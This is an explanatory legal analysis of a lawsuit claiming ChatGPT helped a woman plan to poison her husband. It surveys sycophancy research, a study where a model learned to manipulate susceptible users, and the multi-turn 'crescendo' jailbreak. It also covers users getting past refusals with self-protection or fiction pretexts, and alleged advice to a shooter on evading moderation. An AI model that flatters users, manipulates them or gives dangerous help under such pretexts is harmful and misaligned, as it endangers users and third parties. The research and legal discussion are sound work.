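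People do seem to prefer answers that agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) analysed a large set of human choices between answers, and found that agreement with the user's stated views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. It also found sycophancy in all five AI assistants tested. Many of the researchers worked at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but they found the problem in Anthropic's models too.

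On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o whose training had included an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the chatbot praising terrible ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The company called the updated model's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous", as quoted in Lawdragon's *The attorney who's been ahead of Big Tech for decades* (2026). In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the new reward and several other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

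OpenAI's account of how it tested the update is more damaging than the fault. The update did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Plaintiffs can cite this as a case where OpenAI gave users' approval more weight than the doubts of trained staff. OpenAI can answer that it reversed the update within days, published an explanation and promised to test for sycophancy before future launches.

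The withdrawn update cannot explain the main lawsuits, though. Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents brought the best-known suicide case, died two weeks before the update came out. The police date Cheryl Gates's research from July 2025, more than two months after OpenAI withdrew it. The plaintiffs therefore need to show that the ordinary GPT-4o was also too agreeable. The Raine family's lawyers argue this in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, alleging that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" when it validated whatever Adam expressed.

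Some of OpenAI's own statements support these allegations. On 27 April 2025 Altman wrote that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made its personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", so the problem was not confined to one release. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, it published sycophancy scores, where lower is better, of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In a sample of real conversations, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, not the withdrawn version, so by its own measure the ordinary GPT-4o was nearly three times as sycophantic as the model that replaced it. These scores do not establish how much sycophancy a court should consider too much.

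An average can also hide severe effects on a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) trained a small language model on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of them were open to manipulation, the model learned to recognise and manipulate those users while treating everybody else normally. The setup was artificial, and approval was a much larger part of the training than it was at OpenAI, but the result is a reason not to rely on a user trial in which most people were happy.

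### Advice about a spouse

Gates alleges that ChatGPT amplified his wife's mistrust of him. The research closest to this claim is *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI advice about personal conflicts. The researchers tested 11 models, which endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. One dataset came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked posts where most other forum members thought the poster was at fault. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

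Cheng and colleagues then measured the effect on people in two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, about 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot. Some got an agreeable version and others got one that would challenge them. Those who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted that chatbot more and were keener to use it again.

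That last result matters for Gates's claim that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety, because it means a company could lose users by making its chatbot more honest. The effect on attitudes was modest, though, and came from a single short conversation. Being slower to apologise is also very different from poisoning someone. The experiment was too short to show whether months of daily conversations would have a much larger effect, or whether people would get used to the flattery and discount it.

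The Reddit posts at least came with a crowd's judgement of who was at fault, but there is no such verdict on the Gates marriage. The couple separated in August 2025, and in their custody dispute each accused the other of domestic violence, according to WSOC-TV's *Domestic violence expert says CMS employee poisoning case reveals critical warning signs*. A chatbot given only Cheryl Gates's side had no good basis for telling her that her fears were unfounded or for passing judgement on her husband. The sensible response was to take her fears seriously and direct her to a domestic violence service or a lawyer.

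Gates seems to allege that ChatGPT was the first to suggest that Cheryl Gates's husband was controlling. That would be worse than agreeing with her after she said it, which is the behaviour Cheng and colleagues measured.

OpenAI acknowledged the problem with relationship advice on 4 August 2025, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. It wrote that if someone asks whether to leave a partner, ChatGPT should help them think the question through rather than answer it for them. It also admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. OpenAI had not yet introduced the new behaviour, and according to the police's dates, Cheryl Gates had by then been asking about drug combinations for almost four weeks.

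### From work tool to confidant

Cheryl Gates used ChatGPT for work and household questions before she began discussing her marriage with it, according to Daily Pioneer's summary of the complaint. KFYI reports that the chat logs cited in the complaint show she treated it as a confidant. Other plaintiffs describe the same change. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) describes Jacob Irwin using ChatGPT first for work and later as something like a "life coach". Austin Gordon's mother alleges that the program went from a "super-powered resource" to a friend and then to an "unlicensed therapist", as quoted in CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*.

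The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks. The same two legal organisations brought the Irwin and Carrier suits and that of Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt, and lawyers who bring several similar cases naturally describe them in similar ways. Plaintiffs also come to these lawyers because something went badly wrong, and many other people must have moved from work questions to personal ones without coming to harm.

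The plaintiffs blame ChatGPT's memory and its humanlike manner for this dependence. The model itself is the same for every user, but software saves notes about the user, or finds relevant material in their old chats, and adds it to the text the model reads before it answers. OpenAI extended this to all of a subscriber's past chats in April 2025 and gave free users a lighter version in June. A suspicion that someone typed in one chat can therefore come back weeks later as background information, although nobody has checked it. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also alleges that OpenAI used Lines's intimate details to keep him hooked.

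OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that memory could make sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Independent researchers have since found some evidence of one. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of real chats from 38 people and tested how models answered with and without that history. A stored profile of the user generally made the models more agreeable. The sample was small, and the largest increase they highlight, 45%, was for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, not GPT-4o.

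The human manner is harder to define. GPT-4o wrote in the first person and expressed warmth and concern. According to the Carrier complaint, it titled a set of chats about suicide "Trying Again Together". ChatGPT titles chats automatically, so the title does not show that anyone intended it, but "together" is a disturbing word for software to generate in that setting.

The best experiment on emotional reliance gives the plaintiffs only partial support. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people used GPT-4o for four weeks. People who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and socialised less. But the researchers did not control how long people spent on it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. They did assign the topics, and those results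 conflict with the complaints. People told to discuss personal matters became slightly lonelier but tended to be less dependent than people who could talk about anything. Among the heaviest users, impersonal conversation was associated with greater dependence. If that holds more widely, Cheryl Gates's questions about work and the household may have contributed as much to her habit as what she confided about her marriage.

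### Refusals in long conversations

OpenAI's admission that safety training can degrade as a conversation grows is probably more useful to the plaintiffs than anything else it has published. The degradation probably happens because a model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far. A dangerous question stands out when it comes first, but after a hundred friendly messages it is a small part of the text, surrounded mostly by the model's own earlier help. Developers also find it easier to train and test a model on short exchanges, so they have less control over what happens later in long ones.

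Three Microsoft researchers, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), deliberately exploited this weakness in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. They opened with harmless questions and built gradually on the model's own answers, which usually got leading chatbots to produce forbidden material within ten turns. Nobody has alleged that Cheryl Gates was trying to break the model, but a frightened or angry person could follow a similar path simply by asking the next question that comes to mind.

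Sam Nelson, who died after allegedly taking ChatGPT's advice on drugs, often asked it whether various substances were safe to take. A screenshot from April 2024, a month before GPT-4o came out, shows ChatGPT refusing to answer. His parents allege that the refusals stopped after GPT-4o's release, according to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son*. The timing fits their claim that GPT-4o was more permissive, but Nelson may also have learned which phrasings worked as he kept using the program, and the older model might eventually have answered too.

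Au Yeung, Dalmasso, Foschini and colleagues (2025) introduced a more controlled test, psychosis-bench, in *The Psychogenic Machine*. They wrote 16 conversations in which a simulated user becomes increasingly delusional and moves towards harmful action over 12 messages, and ran each with eight models, which produced 1,536 replies. On scales from 0 to 2, the replies averaged 0.91 for how far they confirmed the delusion and 0.69 for how far they helped with the harmful request. The models offered a safety intervention, such as suggesting professional help, in only about a third of the replies that called for one. In 51 of the 128 conversations, they never offered any.

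Models that went along with the delusion also tended to help with the harm, with a strong correlation of 0.77. This is the closest there is to independent evidence for the link Gates needs between flattery and dangerous help. It does not prove that one caused the other, since a generally careless model would do badly on both. The users were also scripted, whereas a good reply can change a real person's mind. Newer models were not uniformly safer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did best and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst, although they came out within weeks of each other.

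OpenAI says its models now handle long conversations better. In October 2025, it estimated that its latest model stayed more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations based on real situations. That work concerned users in distress, so it is little evidence of how the model would respond to someone calmly planning to hurt another person.

It is also unclear whether the weakness applies to Cheryl Gates. She allegedly used ChatGPT for months, but not necessarily in one long conversation, and a new chat starts empty except for what memory adds. If she asked about poisons at the end of a long chat about her marriage, the safeguards may have weakened as OpenAI describes. OpenAI would find it much harder to explain a failure in a new chat, when the safeguards are strongest.

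### Dangerous questions with an innocent reason

Cheryl Gates allegedly said she was asking about poison to protect herself. Daily Pioneer reports that when she asked ChatGPT whether a particular poison would show up in an autopsy, it answered, "you're asking it for exactly the right reason".

Someone who believes that her husband may poison her has an obvious interest in whether anybody would find out, so the question is less damning than it first seems. The reply is harder to defend, because ChatGPT congratulated her when it could not have known her reason for asking. If the screenshot is accurate, the reply combines the flattery with the safety failure, and a jury would understand that without an expert.

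Adam Raine's parents allege that the innocent reason in his case was fiction, and that ChatGPT told him it could discuss suicide methods if the information was for writing. OpenAI has replied in court that he got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts can be true, because a chatbot can follow one safety rule by offering a helpline number and still break another by answering the question.

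For a long time, developers trained chatbots to make a yes-or-no decision about each request. The model refused if the purpose looked harmful and otherwise helped as fully as it could. Such a model depends heavily on the user's stated reason, which it cannot check. OpenAI's own paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), published with GPT-5, criticised this approach. OpenAI trained the newer model to judge the answer it was about to give instead of the user's purpose. Whoever is asking, the newer model may explain in general terms why something is dangerous but leave out details that would help a poisoner. By changing the method, OpenAI arguably conceded that the old one had a serious gap. The company can reply that every developer used the old method and that it was among the first to publish a better one.

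In the case over the shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had given factual, publicly available answers and had not encouraged harm, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. This defense is fairly strong for a question about whether a garden plant is toxic, which any reference book will answer. It is weaker against the "personalized plan" that Gates alleges, in the words of Law360, because a reference book does not adapt its contents to one intended victim or praise the reader's motives.

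Newer models also help with undisguised requests. For *Killer Apps* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested ten popular chatbots. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios set in the United States and Ireland, including school shootings, bombings and assassinations. They first showed an interest in violence, then asked about targets and weapons. On average, the chatbots helped about three-quarters of the time and discouraged the user in 12% of cases. ChatGPT helped in 61% of cases. Claude and Snapchat's My AI usually refused.

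The researchers ran these tests late in 2025, when GPT-4o was no longer the default, so the weakness did not disappear with that model. OpenAI called the method "flawed and misleading" and said it had since strengthened its safeguards. Some of the answers that counted as help, such as a map of a school, would be harmless in another conversation. The scenarios also differ from the Gates case. The testers asked about public attacks, and a chatbot might treat questions about household poisons more strictly or more loosely. They also made their violent interest fairly plain, which should have made refusal easier, whereas Cheryl Gates allegedly presented herself as the one in danger. The models in Psychosis-bench did less well when the user only hinted at the harmful purpose, which gives some reason to expect worse answers in a case like hers.

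### How many users show signs of trouble

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which OpenAI published in October 2025, estimates that about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed signs of unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT. The company had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first group would be about 560,000 people and the other two about 1.2 million each. Some people probably belong to more than one group.

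These figures estimate how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal thoughts. They are often misread as a count of people ChatGPT has harmed, but many people have these problems before they use a chatbot, and some of them will write about it there. The figures do show that OpenAI knew by then that it had many such users, which bears on what it should have planned for. OpenAI warned that the signs are rare and hard to detect, so small changes in the method could change the estimates a lot. It gave no estimate for users who might be planning to hurt someone else, the group that matters most in the Gates case.

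These studies make it difficult for OpenAI to argue that the alleged behaviour is implausible or that nobody could have foreseen it, but they cannot show what happened to one user. Even if ChatGPT made a million people slightly more suspicious of their partners, that would not establish that it affected Cheryl Gates. A court would need her log, and probably an expert to explain it.

The same October post has the fullest comparison of models. OpenAI asked clinicians to grade answers to difficult mental health conversations, and they found 39% fewer "undesired answers" from the latest GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, a figure that Insurance Journal (2025) also reported. OpenAI picked these conversations for their difficulty, so ordinary ones would have gone better. The clinicians disagreed with one another on roughly a quarter of the answers.

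OpenAI also compared two versions of GPT-5, this time with automated grading. In the hard conversations about psychosis and similar conditions, the October version behaved as OpenAI wanted 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the earlier version, which had been in use since August. The earlier version's score is awkward for OpenAI, which had presented GPT-5 as an improvement in this very area. It may also matter to the Gates case, because that version was ChatGPT's default for most of the period that the police identified.

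### Which model answered Cheryl Gates

Gates blames GPT-4o, but the police affidavit covers a period in which OpenAI replaced it and then partly brought it back.

| Date | ChatGPT | The Gates case |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o | |
| 25–28 April 2025 | OpenAI rolls out the sycophantic update and begins to withdraw it | |
| 8 July 2025 | GPT-4o is the default | Research begins, according to police |
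| 12 July 2025 | GPT-4o is the default | First day on which James Gates reported being incapacitated |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default | |
| 12 August 2025 | GPT-4o is back for all paying users | |
| 18 August 2025 | GPT-5 is the default | Second day on which he reported being incapacitated |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | Research ends, according to police |
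| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | |

The affidavit, as reported by NTD, covers 84 days. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for the first 30 days and GPT-5 for the other 54. The first alleged poisoning falls in the GPT-4o period. The second came 11 days after the switch to GPT-5, but any advice behind it could easily have been given before then.

Which models she could use after 7 August depends on whether she paid for ChatGPT, which the news reports do not mention. Free users could no longer choose GPT-4o, but subscribers could return to it within days because many users had protested. GPT-5 was designed to be less flattering, and some people complained that it had lost its personality, according to Fortune (2025). Paying users still had GPT-4o that December, when Newser's *ChatGPT Now Accused of Aiding a Murder* (2025) reported on another of the suits. Which model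 she used in July is also somewhat uncertain, because free users who reached their limit on GPT-4o got a smaller model for a while, and subscribers could pick from several others.

We Got This Covered's *Public school Karen accused of spiking her husband's energy drink* gives a longer period for the research, from late 2024 to September 2025. If that is right, GPT-4o was the default for most of the research. But the site is an entertainment outlet, the article's headline is mocking, and both NTD and Court TV give the shorter period from the affidavit. The longer period may include the months when she was using ChatGPT for other things.

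The right records would easily show which model wrote the replies. The chat file that users can export from ChatGPT labels each reply with its model, and OpenAI presumably keeps the same information. Gates, who works in cybersecurity and has read the logs, may already know which model it was.

If GPT-5 wrote some of the worst replies, Gates could still sue OpenAI over them, but he could no longer attribute the harm to one unusually flattering model that the company rushed out and later withdrew. Several of the other complaints emphasize that rush, alleging that OpenAI cut months of safety testing to about a week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google event. GPT-5 was tested separately, so Gates would need separate evidence about its testing. If GPT-4o wrote all of the worst replies, OpenAI can reply that it has already removed the cause.

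OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That was several hundred thousand people, and some of them were very upset about the decision. Business customers could keep using GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April.

### Safeguards added since

OpenAI has changed ChatGPT a good deal since the summer of 2025, mostly to protect users who are young or in distress. It promised several safeguards on the day the Raine family sued in August 2025 and introduced the parental controls in September, according to A&E Crime + Investigation. These let parents link a teenager's account to their own, restrict what it can do and receive an alert if the teenager seems to be in danger. In January 2026 the company began estimating users' ages from their behaviour, to apply stricter rules to those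 who seem to be under 18. Cheryl Gates was 43, so neither change would have affected her.

OpenAI also gives users more crisis resources and hotlines, and it sends sensitive conversations to safer models, according to WTOP's *Open AI, Microsoft face lawsuit over ChatGPT's alleged role in Connecticut murder-suicide* (2025). The rerouting seems more relevant to her, because hotlines help people who know that they need help. Software checks each message, and if the subject looks serious, it can hand that reply to a more careful model even when the user has selected another. OpenAI began testing this at the end of September 2025, just as the research described by police was ending. It might have flagged a message from a woman who wrote that she was afraid her husband would poison her. The published tests of rerouting do not cover whether the more careful model would then have withheld the dangerous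 details.

The main addition for users who show a fixation on violence is the automatic ending of chats, which OpenAI announced in October 2026. The company has been less strict about tone. Since December 2025, it has let users turn ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm up or down.

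## How OpenAI disputes liability

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have responded to the Gates suit in court. It could file an answer, which replies to the complaint point by point, or a demurrer, which asks the court to dismiss claims because the law gives no remedy even if the alleged facts are true. A California defendant normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, and lawyers often agree on more time, so the lack of a filing is not surprising. OpenAI's only public response to the suit, a statement about the ban and the police, does not address liability.

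OpenAI has argued much more in other suits. Daily Pioneer reports that chatbot companies in pending cases have claimed that a chatbot's output is protected speech that product liability law does not cover, and have denied direct responsibility for users' crimes. OpenAI will probably use the same arguments against Gates, though it developed some of them for suits over suicide, in which the user was also the victim.

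Gates can try to hold OpenAI liable in two main ways. For a product liability claim, he must prove that ChatGPT is a product, that its design was defective, and that the defect was a substantial factor in his injury. For a negligence claim, he must prove that OpenAI owed him a duty of care, breached it, and thereby contributed to his injury. Under either claim, he must first prove that a poisoning took place.

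### Proving the poisoning

The prosecutors' decision to drop the criminal case does not bind a civil court. If jurors thought it 60% likely that Cheryl Gates poisoned her husband, they would have to acquit her in a criminal trial but could find for him in this civil suit. They could infer the poisoning from the handwritten note, the equipment in the house, the chats and the son's video.

Gates will still need a medical expert to link his symptoms to a substance, without a blood test or an identified powder as evidence. OpenAI could suggest another cause, such as the caffeine in his daily energy drinks, which might explain the "extreme jitteriness" that Daily Pioneer quotes from the complaint.

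His wife's testimony may be hard to get. She lives in North Carolina, so a California court cannot compel her to attend a trial, although Gates's lawyers could question her under oath in her own state. She would have good reason to refuse to answer, because prosecutors could refile the charges. California does not let a jury draw conclusions from such a refusal.

OpenAI can argue both that she did not poison him and that, if she did, she alone is to blame. Defendants often plead in the alternative. If the jury doubted the poisoning, Gates could still seek damages for the distress of discovering the alleged plan, but California courts restrict negligence claims for distress without physical injury.

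### Whether ChatGPT is a product

Under strict liability, a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. California courts apply this rule to goods, but generally not to services or ideas. OpenAI argues that the rule should not apply to ChatGPT because it supplies words.

One of the most relevant precedents is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), brought by two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court that covers California held that the ideas in a book are not a product. But it distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which pilots use as technical tools, and suggested that software might be a product if it fails to work as designed. OpenAI can therefore argue that ChatGPT is like the book, while Gates can argue that it is a technical tool like the charts.

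The best-known ruling on chatbots favours Gates. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of Character.AI, a chatbot service, over her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let the product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. She also allowed claims against Google as a component maker, because the mother alleged that Google had "substantially participated" in integrating its models, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*. In July 2025 she refused to certify the ruling for an early appeal, according to the National Law Review.

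The case then settled. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) treats the product question as open, which seems right because Conway was ruling on allegations, no appeals court reviewed her decision, and it does not bind a judge in San Francisco.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who was handling a large group of suits against social media platforms in Los Angeles, had already taken a different view. In October 2023 she rejected strict liability claims but let negligence claims continue. If the judge in the Gates case follows her, the plaintiff will lose some of his claims but not the whole suit.

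Conway's distinction would also divide Gates's case. The lack of a safeguard that ends suspicious conversations and the way ChatGPT stores and reuses what users confide are both matters of design. What ChatGPT allegedly wrote about poisons looks more like the contents of a book. Gates would have to argue that it wrote those replies because of how OpenAI trained it, which would make the words evidence of a defect rather than the defect itself. In Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, law professor Robin Feldman raised the broader question of whether AI models are more like libraries or "more like active advisors or participants", and Gates's account plainly describes ChatGPT as an adviser.

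### Two tests for a defective design

California has two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Under the risk-benefit test, a jury weighs the design's dangers against its benefits. The jury considers how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what burdens that design would have placed on the maker and other users.

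The California Supreme Court set out both tests in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). It also held that once a plaintiff shows the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This would help Gates considerably, because OpenAI holds most of the evidence about how it trained and tested its models.

Since a 1994 ruling, California judges have reserved the first test for products whose safety ordinary people can judge from everyday experience. OpenAI can argue that a language model is too complex for ordinary people to judge that way. Gates can answer that nobody needs to understand neural networks to expect a chatbot not to help hide poison from a husband. He has the better argument about the worst alleged replies, but his argument about months of flattery is weaker because few people have a settled idea of how agreeable a chatbot should be.

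On the second test, Feldman expects courts to weigh the alleged defect against how a fix would affect the product. If ChatGPT refused every question about poison, it couldn't help a parent whose toddler had just eaten a leaf. Gates therefore needs to propose a narrower change, and he can point to those OpenAI has since announced, such as leaving dangerous details out of answers and automatically ending violent chats. California lets plaintiffs use a maker's later improvements as evidence in a strict liability claim, though not to prove negligence. OpenAI's best answer may be the timing of the chats, because if GPT-5 wrote the worst replies, Gates can hardly present that model as the safer design.

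In the suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI has also begun to defend ChatGPT with figures. It said that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI also accused the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively. The figures show that the safeguards often worked, but also that a user could carry on after 1,800 refusals, which supports the argument that OpenAI needed a way to stop such conversations. They omit the replies that matter most, those in which ChatGPT did not refuse. Bot Mutiny also cites Mother Jones's finding that ChatGPT advised the shooter on avoiding OpenAI's moderation.

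Failure to warn is a harder claim for Gates to argue. A warning protects people who want to avoid harm, and Gates says his wife wanted to cause it. OpenAI had no obvious way to warn him because he was not using the account. He could argue that a notice about ChatGPT's tendency to agree with users might have made her more sceptical of what it wrote about him, but a jury may doubt that the notice would have changed much.

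OpenAI has won one case by relying on its warnings that ChatGPT can make mistakes. On 19 May 2025 a Georgia state court gave it summary judgment, a win without a trial, in a defamation suit by the radio host Mark Walters. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that ChatGPT's disclaimers meant no reasonable person would take its output as fact, and that OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors showed it had not been negligent. In July 2026, however, a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over false accusations by its Bard chatbot, as Claims Journal (2026) reported. Both suits concerned false statements. A warning about mistakes does not answer Gates's complaint about the poison chats, because accurate information would have been more dangerous to him.

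### A duty to someone who did not use the account

Gates's position as an outsider barely weakens his product claims. In 1969 the California Supreme Court allowed bystanders to sue over a defective car that had hit theirs, so a plaintiff need not have bought or used the product. Being an outsider is a much bigger problem for a negligence claim, because people generally have no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's crime.

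California makes an exception for some special relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), its Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. OpenAI argued in its motion to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits that it lacks a therapist's "special duty to warn". Bot Mutiny dates the motion to 7 December 2026, but IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese report, says that OpenAI filed it weeks earlier and that a less redacted version appeared that day.

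OpenAI made a similar argument in September about the shooting at Florida State University. It said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The comparison with a therapist favours OpenAI in most cases. A therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge threats, whereas nobody at OpenAI reads most conversations. The comparison is less convincing when staff have read the chats, as they had before Tumbler Ridge, or when a victim has written to the company. In her *Complaint* (2026), the woman suing as Jane Doe pleads negligence, strict liability and negligent entrustment, which means giving a dangerous thing to someone likely to misuse it. She can cite the account OpenAI restored and her letter naming her stalker. Gates has no comparable evidence,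 because nobody is known to have warned OpenAI about his wife before the police investigated.

Cheryl Gates's husband would have a stronger argument if he claimed that OpenAI helped create the danger. California courts treat making a situation worse differently from failing to rescue someone. In 1975 the state's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station whose contest had teenage listeners racing after a disc jockey. Two of them forced another driver off the road and killed him. The station owed that driver a duty, even though he wasn't in the contest, because it had encouraged the race. If ChatGPT encouraged Gates or helped her plan, her husband can make a similar argument against OpenAI.

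A judge can still refuse to recognise a duty on policy grounds, after considering how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected with it, and what burden a duty would impose. OpenAI can cite the burden of monitoring private conversations on a huge scale. That is a better argument against a duty to report users than against a duty to train a model not to help them. Plaintiffs have sometimes failed to distinguish between these duties. According to PBS, the suit in the Florida State case says ChatGPT should have had guardrails to alert someone that police might need to investigate.

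Two recent decisions bear on duties to non-users, but neither settles the matter. On 13 April 2026, Judge Harold Kahn of San Francisco Superior Court ordered OpenAI to keep the account of Doe's alleged stalker blocked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order restricted a user's access for a non-user's safety, but it was temporary, and OpenAI had already suspended the account.

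Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that in November a California appeal court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against social media companies over children's mental health. OpenAI may cite the ruling as a limit on who can sue. However, Gates says he was the target himself, while the districts' claims arose from injuries to children.

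### Whether the chats made a difference

In California, conduct is a substantial factor in causing harm if a reasonable person would think it contributed more than trivially to that harm. It need not be the only cause, but it is usually not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

OpenAI can argue that Cheryl Gates could have found the same facts with a search engine, though a search engine would not have tailored a plan to one person, as ChatGPT allegedly did. The plaintiff would also have to show that ChatGPT gave the advice before the poisoning, which is doubtful for the alleged attempt in June 2025, and that the advice resembled what happened. If Cheryl Gates never followed it, the link between the advice and the poisoning would be weak.

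The effect of the earlier conversations is harder to prove. Gates claims that they deepened his wife's mistrust until she was ready to harm him, but marriages often break down without a chatbot's involvement. An expert could compare her messages over time and look for suspicions that first appeared in ChatGPT's replies, but only she could say whether those replies influenced her.

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs claim that updates to ChatGPT in autumn 2025 made violent material easier to obtain. OpenAI replied that the shooter complained about the newer version after a series of cautious answers and said she would switch to another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If so, the new safeguards put her off, and other influences may have taken ChatGPT's place before the attack. But the safeguards would not undo advice she had already received.

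Resolving such disputes requires the whole log, and OpenAI has had trouble keeping logs out of public view. On 3 December 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, refused a blanket request to seal the Tumbler Ridge chats quoted in court papers, but allowed narrow redactions for weapons guidance and third parties. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, applies to ChatGPT. Gates could cite the ruling if OpenAI tried to keep his wife's chats sealed, although it does not concern causation.

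No court is known to have decided whether ChatGPT's replies were a legal cause of a killing. The closest case to get past an early challenge concerns a man in Greenwich, Connecticut, who killed his mother and then himself. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in San Francisco refused to dismiss or pause the case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

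OpenAI had argued only that a related state case should go first. It relied on a doctrine that lets a federal court step aside for a similar state suit, and Seeborg replied that the doctrine does not require a court to do so, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. The ruling settled only that the federal suit could continue alongside the state one, not whether the claims are sound.

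### The user's crime as a superseding cause

Even if ChatGPT contributed to the harm, OpenAI can argue that Cheryl Gates's alleged crime broke the legal link between the two. A later crime normally does this only if the defendant had no reason to expect it. For example, a shop that sells a kitchen knife is not responsible if the customer stabs someone, because it had no reason to think that the customer was dangerous. The shop could be responsible if the customer had said that the knife was for a stabbing.

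The two sides disagree about what OpenAI should have foreseen, and in how much detail. OpenAI says it could not have known about the particular attack in the Florida State case. The plaintiffs point to the pattern of the gunman's chats, which they allege "cumulatively" gave reason to fear a plan, possibly one aimed at his own university, according to CyberScoop. They also say ChatGPT could recall his earlier conversations, so OpenAI had the means to connect them.

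Gates could argue that foreseeability is easier to show in his case because his wife's questions allegedly concerned one particular man. Courts are also reluctant to excuse a defendant whose carelessness lay in failing to guard against the kind of harm that occurred. That would apply here if OpenAI was at fault for lacking a safeguard against planned violence. OpenAI would respond that she gave self-protection as her reason, so it had no more cause to expect a crime than a pharmacist who answers a frightened customer. Which argument prevails would probably depend on the order of the chats.

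Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system also cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore could not tell a jury that GPT-4o acted on its own and that nobody at the company chose its replies. But the law still allows arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so OpenAI can blame Cheryl Gates.

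The law will probably have little practical effect, because OpenAI's known defences blame users or deny that it owed a duty, and neither depends on the model having acted independently. The chats also took place before the law came into force, so OpenAI could object to applying it to them. Gates could reply that the law governs what a defendant may argue at trial, and the trial has not happened yet.

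### Section 230

OpenAI also has defences that could defeat a claim regardless of what Gates proves about the poisoning. According to Lawler, a journalist at The Verge, OpenAI used one of them in its November 2025 answer to the Raine family's suit, arguing that Section 230 blocks the family's claims.

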